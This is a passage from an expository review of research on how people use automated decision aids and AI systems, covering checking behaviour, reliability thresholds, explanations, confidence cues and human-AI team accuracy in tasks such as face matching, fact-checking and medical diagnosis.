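After the early failure, trust fell sharply and then slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but people who had seen the failure inspected more of the necessary readings throughout the session (97%, against 92% in the other group). They spent no measurably longer checking, so the other group saved very little time by skipping checks, and it is hard to defend the skipping as efficient. Five percentage points of extra checking also seems too little to explain the whole drop in errors, so the early failure may have made people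 more attentive to the readings they opened.

People appear to learn about the specific kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 23 students on the same simulation. For about half of them, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Afterwards, the first group inspected the system more often while no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The next time the aid missed a fault, 18% of the first group and 80% of the second overlooked it too. After that one experience, only 22% of the second group overlooked the next fault the aid missed.

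But the missed alarms did not change how people treated diagnoses. Both groups inspected about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and they were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. Training meant to prepare operators for an aid's failures should therefore include each kind of failure the aid can produce.

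The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey wrote with Parasuraman in 2010, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong advice. These experiments support the conclusion about instructions, because people made such errors even though everyone had been warned. In the later study, experiencing a failure reduced the errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

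### Acting in order to find out

The interventions that people tended to skip in the life-support task were meant to yield information. Moves in the ship task also yield information. In *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987) studied whether people use such actions well when they have an aid.

Kleinmuntz and Thomas had participants choose treatments for simulated patients with an unknown disease. Participants could diagnose the disease before treating it, or treat early and learn from the patient's response. The experimenters varied how risky the treatments were and whether participants had an aid that made the patient's response easier to interpret. This aid was closer to the history trails in the ship task than to a highlight, because it helped people interpret evidence and did not recommend an answer.

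A simple case shows why both should matter. A patient has one of four equally likely diseases, each with its own one-day treatment, and a three-day set of tests would identify which one. Testing first cures the patient in four days. Trying the treatments one after another takes two and a half days on average, including one and a half wrong treatments. Treating first is therefore better if a wrong treatment does less harm than one day's delay. It also requires seeing whether each treatment has worked, and an aid for reading the patient's response would help with that.

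Both the aid and the level of risk affected how well people did. But most participants did not use a strategy of acting and observing, even in conditions where it would have given better results. People get only part of the benefit of an aid that makes actions more informative if they keep deliberating as they did without it. This problem is hard to see in the ship task, because players have to move to get any evidence.

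### Time limits and competing tasks

People check less when checking delays something they want. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others with an earlier version of the life-support task. Its most automated aid carried out the repair unless the user vetoed it within a fixed time, so accepting the diagnosis quickly saved no time. Users of this aid spent more time checking than users of a less automated one. In the 2012 experiment, a quick confirmation started the repair sooner, and users of the most automated aid checked less. The two experiments differ in other ways, and Manzey and colleagues warn that practice and time pressure make the earlier result harder to interpret. Still, a fixed waiting period before an aid acts might be an easy way to encourage checking where the delay does no harm.

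A later paper, also called *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* but subtitled *The impact of time pressure*, found in two experiments that time pressure made decisions worse. An aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment, and person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. Time pressure could have helped people whose aid was better than they were by making them defer to it, but rushed people evidently did not just hand the decision over. They may have kept mixing the advice with their own judgement as that judgement got worse, much like the hurried user in the example by Lehner and colleagues.

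Other work can compete for attention, just as a deadline can. The 2010 review concludes that poor monitoring of automation occurs when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. But attention taken from the aid may improve performance on another task. In the 2012 experiment, participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute while they dealt with faults, and those with the most automated aid became better at this as soon as they got it. Measuring only how thoroughly they verified diagnoses would have missed this improvement.

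### Telling saved effort from careless checking

It makes sense to check less when checking takes more time than it is worth. If an aid is wrong in 1 case out of 20, and a full check exposes 60% of its mistakes, then 100 checks prevent 3 errors, or one error for about every 33 checks. Checking every case is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies that effort, as it surely does when the error is missing a failing oxygen supply, but probably doesn't when it is mislabelling a holiday photograph.

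Neither the number of checks nor overall accuracy can show whether a particular person is checking the right amount. The number of checks falls whether people skip redundant readings or essential ones. If the aid is rarely wrong, careless checking barely lowers overall accuracy. In the second life-support experiment, the aid made one wrong diagnosis in 21, and a fifth of the people who had not previously seen it fail followed that diagnosis. This would lower their overall accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

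A more informative measure would be the time saved for each additional error. A researcher could measure this by planting wrong recommendations whose contradicting evidence is known in advance, and requiring a full check on a random selection of cases. Suppose that people who are free to skip readings save 5 seconds on each of 100 cases, but miss 2 planted errors that the required check would have exposed. They have saved 250 seconds per error, and whoever is responsible for the system can decide whether the time saved justifies the errors. The random selection matters because people who check thoroughly by choice may also be better at the task. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, those who caught the wrong diagnosis had inspected 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, against 49% for those who missed it, but this does not prove that making the second group inspect more readings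 would have helped them.

The ship task has no fixed list of necessary readings, because what the player needs to see depends on how the ships move. Researchers could instead test whether the decision to stop depends on the strength of the evidence. A player who saves effort efficiently will accept the highlight early if the highlighted ship has followed them on 11 of 12 moves, but will keep moving if it has followed them on only 7. A player who stops after 12 moves in both cases is not checking the aid, even if they make the same number of moves on average as the efficient player.

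## How reliability, difficulty and presentation change the benefit

The reliability designers most often see given as the minimum for a useful aid is 70%. This figure comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of automated diagnosis. They related each aid's reliability to how much it improved or worsened people's performance. The fitted line crossed zero at about 70%, so below that level people did worse on average with an aid than without one.

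Recent papers still use the figure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give it as a range of 70–75% in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) chose an aid with 75% reliability in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, partly because that exceeds the threshold.

### Why no single minimum fits every task

An average over 20 studies depends on how good the people in those studies were without help. In a task with two possible answers, an aid makes no difference if accuracy with it equals unaided accuracy, u. For someone who accepts a share a of right advice and rejects a share b of wrong advice, the earlier formula for aided accuracy puts that point at:

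break-even reliability = (u − b) / (a − b)

Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and rejects half of wrong advice will benefit from any aid that is more than 50% reliable if they are right 70% of the time alone. If they are right 78% of the time alone, the aid has to be more than 70% reliable, and if they are right 86% of the time, more than 90%.

In practice, a and b change too. Skilled people probably reject more of the wrong advice, and the aircraft experiments with 75% and 95% reliable aids suggest that people rely more directly on the more reliable one. Someone who gave independent advice the right weight would not lose accuracy on such a judgement, however poor the aid, so a minimum like 70% partly measures how badly people use poor aids.

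The 70% minimum fails most clearly as a rule when the task is hard. People working alone found the hostile ship in about 54% of trials. An aid with 65% reliability would fall below the minimum, but copying it every time would raise their accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Experiments on both sides of the line also fit poorly with a fixed minimum. The 60% aid for a signal detection task left people's sensitivity about where it was. One of the aids that Zhang and colleagues tested was right only half the time, in a task with two answers, and it did not measurably lower accuracy, although it did slow people down. Above the line, the 75% aid that Tatasciore and colleagues used seems to have added almost nothing in its plainer form. Their participants were right on 82–84% of practice missions alone and on about 82.5% with the aid. (The practice missions came first and there were only 20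 of them, so this comparison is rough.)

### Following the aid only on hard cases

A person's unaided accuracy also varies from case to case, so the same aid can be worth following on some cases and not on others. Researchers in Sydney ran three experiments with an aid that was right 70% of the time on every kind of case, and the participants, psychology students, knew this. The students should have ignored the aid on easy cases, where they were right more than 90% of the time on their own, and copied it on hard cases, where they did little better than chance.

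In the first experiment, one group looked for cancer in mammograms and another judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The aid's cue appeared automatically. On easy cases with a cue, people were right 89% of the time with mammograms and 92% with dots, so the weaker aid did not lower their accuracy. On hard cases with a cue, they were right 59% of the time with mammograms and 60% with dots. That was 13 points better than without the cue for mammograms and 4 points better for dots, but at least 10 points worse than if they had copied the aid.

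The second experiment used only the dots, and its 162 participants had to press a key and wait one second to get advice. Half of them asked on no more than about 7 of the 240 easy trials. On hard trials, they asked 30–40% of the time. This was enough to produce a result that is rare in this literature, shown in the following figures, which assume equal numbers of easy and hard trials, as in the experiment.

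| | Easy trials | Hard trials | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone, in training | 94% | 53% | 73% |
| Aid alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Students with the aid | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Students on easy trials, aid on hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Students working with the aid did better than either the students or the aid alone. On hard trials, students who had asked for advice mostly accepted it and did not spot the aid's errors. To benefit, they only had to notice which trials they found hard. Practice may account for a point or two of the gain over training.

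So people can tell which cases they need help with, at least when easy and hard cases differ this much. In the easy displays, 20–25% of the dots moved together, compared with 1–2% in the hard ones. People may not notice smaller differences, as in Patton's warehouse experiment, where harder codes barely changed people's confidence.

The students lacked a reason to ask more often, so the researchers tried several kinds of feedback to give them one. Practice on hard trials, with the right answer shown after each one, raised requests on those trials from 30% to 40%. A summary of each block's results had no overall effect, but it lowered requests from 24% to 15% of all trials among students who had practised only on easy trials. These students may have used the summaries to follow their own progress, and kept trying to improve at something that hardly anyone can do.

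In the third experiment, the summaries also gave the aid's score, and half of the 65 students received a hint that relying on the aid for every hard trial would get 70% of them right. Students requested the aid on 56% of hard trials with the hint and 47% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Both rates were higher than in the second experiment, but this is only a rough comparison because a new bonus scheme also rewarded good scores on hard trials. Even students who had been told the best strategy and had seen their own scores beside the aid's used it on little more than half of the hard trials. Some told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the aid, and the one-second wait may have put others off.

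Feedback on hard cases therefore seems necessary, but it also has to cover the aid's accuracy on those cases. Suppose an aid is right on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. Its average is still 70%, but a person who relied on it whenever a case looked hard would do worse on those cases than by guessing. Many real aids are probably also less accurate on the cases people find hard, and the Sydney experiments were designed to avoid this problem.

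### Does help on hard cases save time?

Zhang and colleagues crossed the aid's reliability with the task's difficulty and measured speed as well as accuracy. Students had up to two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Two of the four shapes were harder to classify because they were near the boundary. A cartoon face above the shape suggested an answer. One face was right 82% of the time and another 50%. In the first experiment, students worked with each face and without aid in separate sessions.

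To compare speed with and without advice, they used a capacity coefficient, which takes in the whole spread of response times where an average would hide it. For any moment t after the shape appears, let F(t) be the share of answers that people have given by then, counting only trials that they get right. The coefficient is:

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

Suppose that after 0.6 seconds people have given half of their answers when alone and 60% with the aid. Then C is −0.69 / −0.51, or about 1.4. If they have given only 40% with the aid, C is about 0.8. C is above 1 when advice speeds people up and below 1 when it slows them down. A value of 1 is usually called "unlimited capacity", which means only that answers come as fast with the aid as without it.

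In most conditions, C did not differ reliably from 1. It fell below 1 when either aid gave wrong advice on an easy shape. It was somewhat higher for hard shapes than for easy ones, but even right advice on a hard shape made people no faster overall than they were alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people had a significant advantage when an aid helped with hard shapes, which is true only in comparison with easy shapes. *Effects of Automation Accuracy and Task Difficulty on Decision-Making Efficiency*, an earlier conference abstract by Cheng, Huang and colleagues that appears to describe the same research, did report values above 1 for hard shapes with the accurate aid. In the 2025 paper, such values appear only between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, and the test over all response times does not confirm them.

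The accuracy results are more puzzling. In the first experiment, the 82% aid raised accuracy on hard shapes by only about 1 point over working alone, which could be due to chance. In the second, with 36 new students and all three conditions shuffled together, the same aid clearly raised accuracy on hard shapes. One would expect a larger benefit in the first experiment, because people can get to know an aid better when they have it for a whole session.

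Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the first experiment and none from the second. The four were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that they were not engaged in the task. But students who sensibly copied a good aid whenever a shape was hard to judge would also have got most of these shapes wrong. If the four were copying, the first experiment understates how much a good aid helps with hard shapes.

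Shuffling did change the speed results. Wrong advice now slowed people regardless of which aid gave it or how hard the shape was, and efficiency no longer depended on difficulty. With a different face on each trial, people may have stopped keeping track of which face to trust and instead compared each suggestion with the shape.

### Cues that point and cues that describe

The way an aid presents its advice can matter as much as how often it is right. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 students search a room for one of 48 small objects made of coloured toy bricks. The students studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which draws images over the wearer's view. In one condition, a green arrow pointed to the target wherever they turned their heads. In another,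 a small map marked its position, and in a third, the picture of the target stayed in view. They also searched without help.

For half of the students, the cues were wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, a lookalike replaced the target in the room. The right response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

| | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong | Accuracy overall, 83% reliable cue |
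|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | about 76% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | about 74% |

Without a cue, students were correct about 65% of the time. Compared with no cue, the arrow saved about 10 seconds per search, whereas the icon made searches slower. When the cue was wrong, students' accuracy was almost the same with the map as with the arrow.

The drop from 89% to 13% looks alarming, but at this level of reliability the arrow was still at least as good overall and far faster. The balance would shift with a worse aid. If people kept responding as they did here, the icon would give higher accuracy than the arrow below a reliability of about 77%. Compared with no cue, the arrow would start to do harm below about 68% and the icon only below about 59%. The arrow's break-even point happens to lie close to the famous 70%, but the icon's does not, even though the people and the task were the same.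 (People would probably trust a less reliable arrow less, which would lower its break-even point.)

Warden and colleagues attribute the difference to how compelling the cues are. People are more likely to follow an arrow without checking it if it seems to belong to the room. The students took longer when the arrow was wrong, so they weren't following it completely blindly, but any doubt they had seldom changed their answer.

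Another explanation has more to do with information than with how compelling a cue is. On a "wrong" trial, the arrow pointed to a false target, while the icon still showed a correct picture of the true target, which was absent. A student with the icon could compare the lookalike with the picture and see that a brick had the wrong colour, but a student with the arrow had to rely on a memory several seconds old. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but showing the arrow together with the picture could, because the arrow would be just as compelling and students wouldn't need to remember the target. If people still chose the lookalike, the cause would be how compelling the arrow is.

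It is also unclear how much of the error the arrow caused. Warden and colleagues compare the failures with an unaided error rate of about 30%, but most unaided trials had a target to find. When the target was missing, people searching alone may also have mistaken the lookalike for it quite often. The figures for wrong cues come from two trials per student for each cue, although the gap between arrow and icon is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

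A display can also fail by arriving late. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, had 56 students judge quickly whether a bar was short or long. A 95% reliable aid coloured the display green for short and red for long. Some blocks also had a line across the display at the height that best separates short bars from long ones, so that people could compare the bar with the line instead of their memory of earlier bars.

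| Display | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time when short and long bars were equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Bar only | 1.73 | 0.70 s |
| Line | 1.81 | 0.68 s |
| Aid | 1.96 | 0.80 s |
| Aid and line | 2.14 | 0.77 s |

Only the two supports together clearly improved sensitivity over the bare bar. A d′ of 2.14 corresponds to about 86% accuracy for someone who favours neither answer, so the students were again far less accurate than the 95% they could have reached by copying the aid. The aid slowed them by about a tenth of a second, and the capacity coefficient was at or below 1. Kneeland and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy may not have been worth the delay.

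But the delay probably has more to do with the timing of the display than with its design. The colour appeared at a random moment, on average 0.68 seconds after the bar. On about a third of trials, someone who needs 0.7 seconds to judge a bar alone would be ready to answer before the advice appeared, and could then either ignore the aid or wait for it. Advice that appeared with the bar might have saved time. Students who began with hard bars used the aid more efficiently with whichever display they saw second, which suggests that they were still learning how to use it.

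### Showing the aid's reasoning

An arrow shows which option an aid recommends, but not why. Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether explaining the recommendation helps, in a task where 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to agree or choose the other vehicle.

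For 100 missions, the students saw the recommendation and the weights. For another 100, they also saw bar graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had counted. When the aid made a mistake, the graphs reflected it. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

| | Recommendation and weights only | With the aid's reasoning |
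|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | about 82.5% | about 86.5% |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

Seeing the aid's reasoning made people faster and more accurate, and they reported less workload. They were several points more accurate than when they had practiced alone, and more than 11 points more accurate than the aid. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more of the aid's correct advice. People could have found the aid's mistakes by comparing the graphs with the map, but they caught hardly any more mistakes than they did without the reasoning.

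### Why confidence information changed so little

Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Students followed the aid more often when it was highly confident, accepting 91% of its right advice and rejecting 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice and rejected 74% of its wrong advice. Yet overall they did no better than students without the labels, at about 85% against 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

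Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out. The possible gain from the labels was also small. By the formula for the best cutoff, a person who is right 83% of the time alone could reach about 86.4% with an unlabelled aid that is 75% reliable, and about 88% if they knew which recommendations were 90% reliable and which were 60% reliable. An experiment with some 65 people in each group would probably miss a gain of less than 2 points, even if everyone used the labels perfectly.

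When the aid was "somewhat confident", the students' response was close to the best one, which is to accept 88% of its right advice and reject 77% of its wrong advice. But when it was highly confident, they were too sceptical, much like the people who sorted coloured dots with a 93% reliable aid. The students should have accepted about 98% of the highly confident aid's right advice, even if that meant catching only 42% of its mistakes.

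Confidence information helps more when it can change which answer is best. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on in-flight icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence followed its wrong advice less often, and some said they disagreed whenever confidence was low. If there were only two possible answers, disagreeing would be right 75% of the time. When advice is 60% reliable, a person without a strong opinion should still follow it, so a low-confidence warning changes few decisions.

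### Letting people choose how much to see

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people study an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it, using the same kind of vehicle task and an 80% reliable aid. Across two experiments with 161 students, those who could choose the fuller display did so on 41% of missions. Thirty-three students never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

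Choosing when to show the extra detail also increased workload in the first experiment. It did not improve accuracy over a fixed display, but this is weak evidence against letting people choose, because the fuller display did not reliably improve overall accuracy in these experiments even when everyone had it. In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the two displays alternated at random. Either of these may have weakened the fuller display's benefit. When the researchers pooled all their experiments with this task, the fuller display did improve accuracy.

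### Why explanations may work for vehicles and fail for ships

Explaining the highlight had no clear effect on accuracy in the hostile-ship experiment. The obvious explanation for the difference from the vehicle task is memory. Students can see everything they need to check a vehicle recommendation on the screen. A player who is told how often a ship has shadowed them can't check the count, because the earlier moves are no longer shown.

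This would be more convincing if people had used the vehicle explanations to check the aid. But they rejected 72% of its wrong advice without the explanations and 73% with them, so better checking cannot explain why they became more accurate. More likely, the graphs saved them the effort of adding the effect of rain to a travel time and comparing the totals, so they could confirm a good recommendation sooner and with fewer mistakes. The explanation in the ship task saved no such effort, because the highlight already showed which ship had the highest count and the explanation only added the count itself.

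The two tasks may also differ less than they seem to. Each student in the 2024 vehicle experiment made 100 decisions with the fuller display and 100 without it. In the ship experiment, each player had only 16 trials with the aid, and different people saw the two versions of it, so a gain of 4 points, as in the vehicle task, could easily have gone unnoticed.

Changing one feature of each task at a time would help to settle this. Hiding the figures on the vehicle map after a few seconds should remove the benefit of the graphs if memory is the problem, but preserve or even increase it if the benefit comes from saved effort. In the ship task, a running count beside each of the six ships would spare players the memorising and the reading, and show them at a glance when the highlighted ship was only just ahead.

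## Results with professionals and current AI systems

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and most of the aids were simple programs or simulations. Trained professionals with a modern AI system might do better. Testing this requires measuring the person alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases. Many studies don't measure the system alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on it. Most studies that do measure it use fixed cases.

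### The average over many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that all measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was largest where the AI was better than people. Where people were better than the AI, the pair did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

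Skilled people may know better when to trust the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but a simpler explanation might be enough. In more than 95% of these systems, the person had the final say, so they could ignore a weak AI and lose nothing but had to defer to a strong one to do well. The earlier example of someone who moves their cutoff only half as far as they should shows the same reversal, because with the same skill that person does better than a weaker aid and worse than a stronger one.

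The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the pair. Suppose the person and the AI each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measured score has a typical chance error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will then average nearly 77%, so a pair whose true accuracy is also 75% will seem to fall short. This bias matters when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but it can't explain much of the shortfall where the AI was clearly better.

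About 85% of the measured effects came from tasks in which people chose among set options, as they do in the ship and aircraft tasks. In these tasks, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair performed better by 0.19, though that difference could be due to chance.

The October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of papers. Across 54 experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 with all experiments included and by 0.20 without eight outliers. The pair did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Participants from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments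 with them may understate what professionals gain. These last two findings are exploratory, and the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, using another company's model, found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30. These checks are more reassuring about copying errors than about missed papers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. Neither meta-analysis separates fixed evidence from evidence that people gather over time.

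### Matching faces with a very accurate system

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with British adults from an online panel. These seem to be the five that Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants saw two photographs and said whether they showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with a line below the question such as "Computer says: same". The photographs stayed on screen until the participant answered, and no new evidence appeared in that time. Control groups who never got advice did not improve in the second half, so practice doesn't explain the gains with advice.

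| Aid | Reliability | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Gain over the person | Gain over the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | +8.0 | −14.1 |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | +10.4 | −11.0 |
| Verdict, reliability known | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | +7.4 | −8.9 |
| Verdict, reliability unknown | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | +7.0 | −11.7 |
| Errors on pairs that are easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | +7.6 | −7.6 |
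| Errors on pairs that are hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | +6.6 | −7.4 |

In every row, aided accuracy is no higher than the average of the person's unaided accuracy and the aid's accuracy. People would reach that average by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. The people in the first row knew that the aid was right 97.6% of the time, but they still rejected between 12 and 14 of its 82 correct verdicts.

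In the row with easy errors, the aid was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people get right alone. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch these errors, accept the aid's other answers and beat the aid. Instead, participants were less accurate on those pairs when the aid mislabelled them. They gained about as much from this aid as from one that made errors on pairs people also get wrong.

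The software used for the simulation made no errors on the 168 pairs, so Carragher and Hancock had to add errors, mostly on the pairs nearest to the software's decision threshold. With the real system and these photographs, a person making the final decision could only have lowered accuracy.

Carragher and Hancock cite a 2014 study by White and colleagues in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, though individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%. Officers might still use an aid more sensibly because they have worked with one for years, but these five experiments can't settle whether they do.

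### Which statements to leave to people

An organisation can also split the cases, so that the AI decides some and people decide the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used one experiment to work out how to choose the split and a second to test the answer. Participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. They could search the web for as long as they liked, and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. So they gathered evidence over time and decided when to stop. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiments ran in 2024. It had no web access, and supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

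The method needs one curve. For each probability x that the AI might state, V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides instead, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then:

leave the statement to a person if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

At x = 0.5 the AI is no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. At x = 0.24, calling the statement false is right 76% of the time, and people were right about 73% of the time. People and the AI were equally accurate at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so people should decide the statements between those values and the AI should decide the others.

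The same curve can predict people's accuracy under a policy before anyone tests it. People who get no advice know only that 65% of the statements are true, so their accuracy should be V(0.65), or about 67%. These predictions assume that accuracy depends only on the probability people are given, not on how the AI arrived at it. In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. In the second, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each under five policies.

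| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People who see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |
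| AI alone | – | 73.3% | 0 s |

With the AI's advice on every statement, people did over 3 points better than alone but a point worse than the AI, as in the laboratory studies. Having the AI decide the statements it was confident about and people decide the rest was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them made no detectable difference.

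All predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual results. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

These participants were not strong fact-checkers. They scored 69% alone, while answering "true" every time would have scored 65%. Professionals would have a higher V, and the rule would leave more of the statements to them. With a better AI, the rule leaves people fewer statements. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and kept the human curve.

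| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People advised on every statement (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, advising people on everything would lose more than 3 points, and the best split would gain less than half a point over the AI alone. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the human curve comes from statements that were hard for GPT-4o without a web search, and statements that are still hard for Sol after a search are probably harder for people. Agarwal and colleagues also audited 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

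### Doctors with language models

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a small gain given that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the doctors in the 2024 trial had not known how to use the model, so they gave 70 doctors a more structured way of working with it. They used the same cases and scoring. Some doctors pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4 before answering. The others answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers and received a comparison of their opinion with the model's. The score covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence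 for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it measures the quality of reasoning rather than the share of correct diagnoses.

Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone scored 87%, though the paper's abstract gives 90%. The difference between the AI and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but the AI's score is based on only 30 responses, so the study could have missed a difference of several points. When the AI went second, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

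The improvement on the 2024 results can't be confidently attributed to the structure, because the two trials involved different doctors at different times, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned between them. The AI also laid out its diagnoses, evidence and next steps much as the score sheet required, so copying its answer would have scored well. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. If so, its second opinion was more likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes.

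All those cases were complete on the page. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made doctors gather the evidence, which brings the task much closer to the hostile ships. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who revealed only what the doctor asked about. In a random half or so of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed likely diagnoses and suggested questions. The cases were deliberately difficult. (The assistant's maker is among the authors' affiliations.)

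Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. The first diagnosis listed was right in 56% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer, as doctors had more to read and more questions to consider. In the ship task, by contrast, the highlight let people stop gathering evidence sooner, as would be expected of a good aid that gives advice early.

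The assistant also ran in the unaided consultations without showing doctors its suggestions, so these can be compared with the doctors' own answers. The results below follow from the published counts, assuming the assistant's leading suggestion was right whenever Cusacovich and colleagues did not class it as wrong.

| Doctor's first diagnosis was right | When the AI's suggestion was right | When the AI's suggestion was wrong |
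|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 82% (73 of 89) | 12% (6 of 51) |
| Doctor did not see it | 64% (47 of 73) | 30% (14 of 47) |

Seeing a correct suggestion raised the doctors' accuracy by about 18 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. The doctors gained overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. They overturned 16 correct suggestions and corrected only 6 wrong ones, which put them about 7 points below the AI. That comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it could rate several diagnoses as highly likely at once. Cusacovich and colleagues found no clear difference between assisted doctors and the AI in their own test, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

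This AI could not have worked alone either, because it had information only from the questions the doctor asked, much as the ship aid had data only on the movements the player provoked.

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and did harm in the easiest. These figures are surely exaggerated, because they defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors got wrong in this same experiment, and each case had only about three unaided attempts. Some cases counted as hard through bad luck and would have looked easier the next time, even without the AI.

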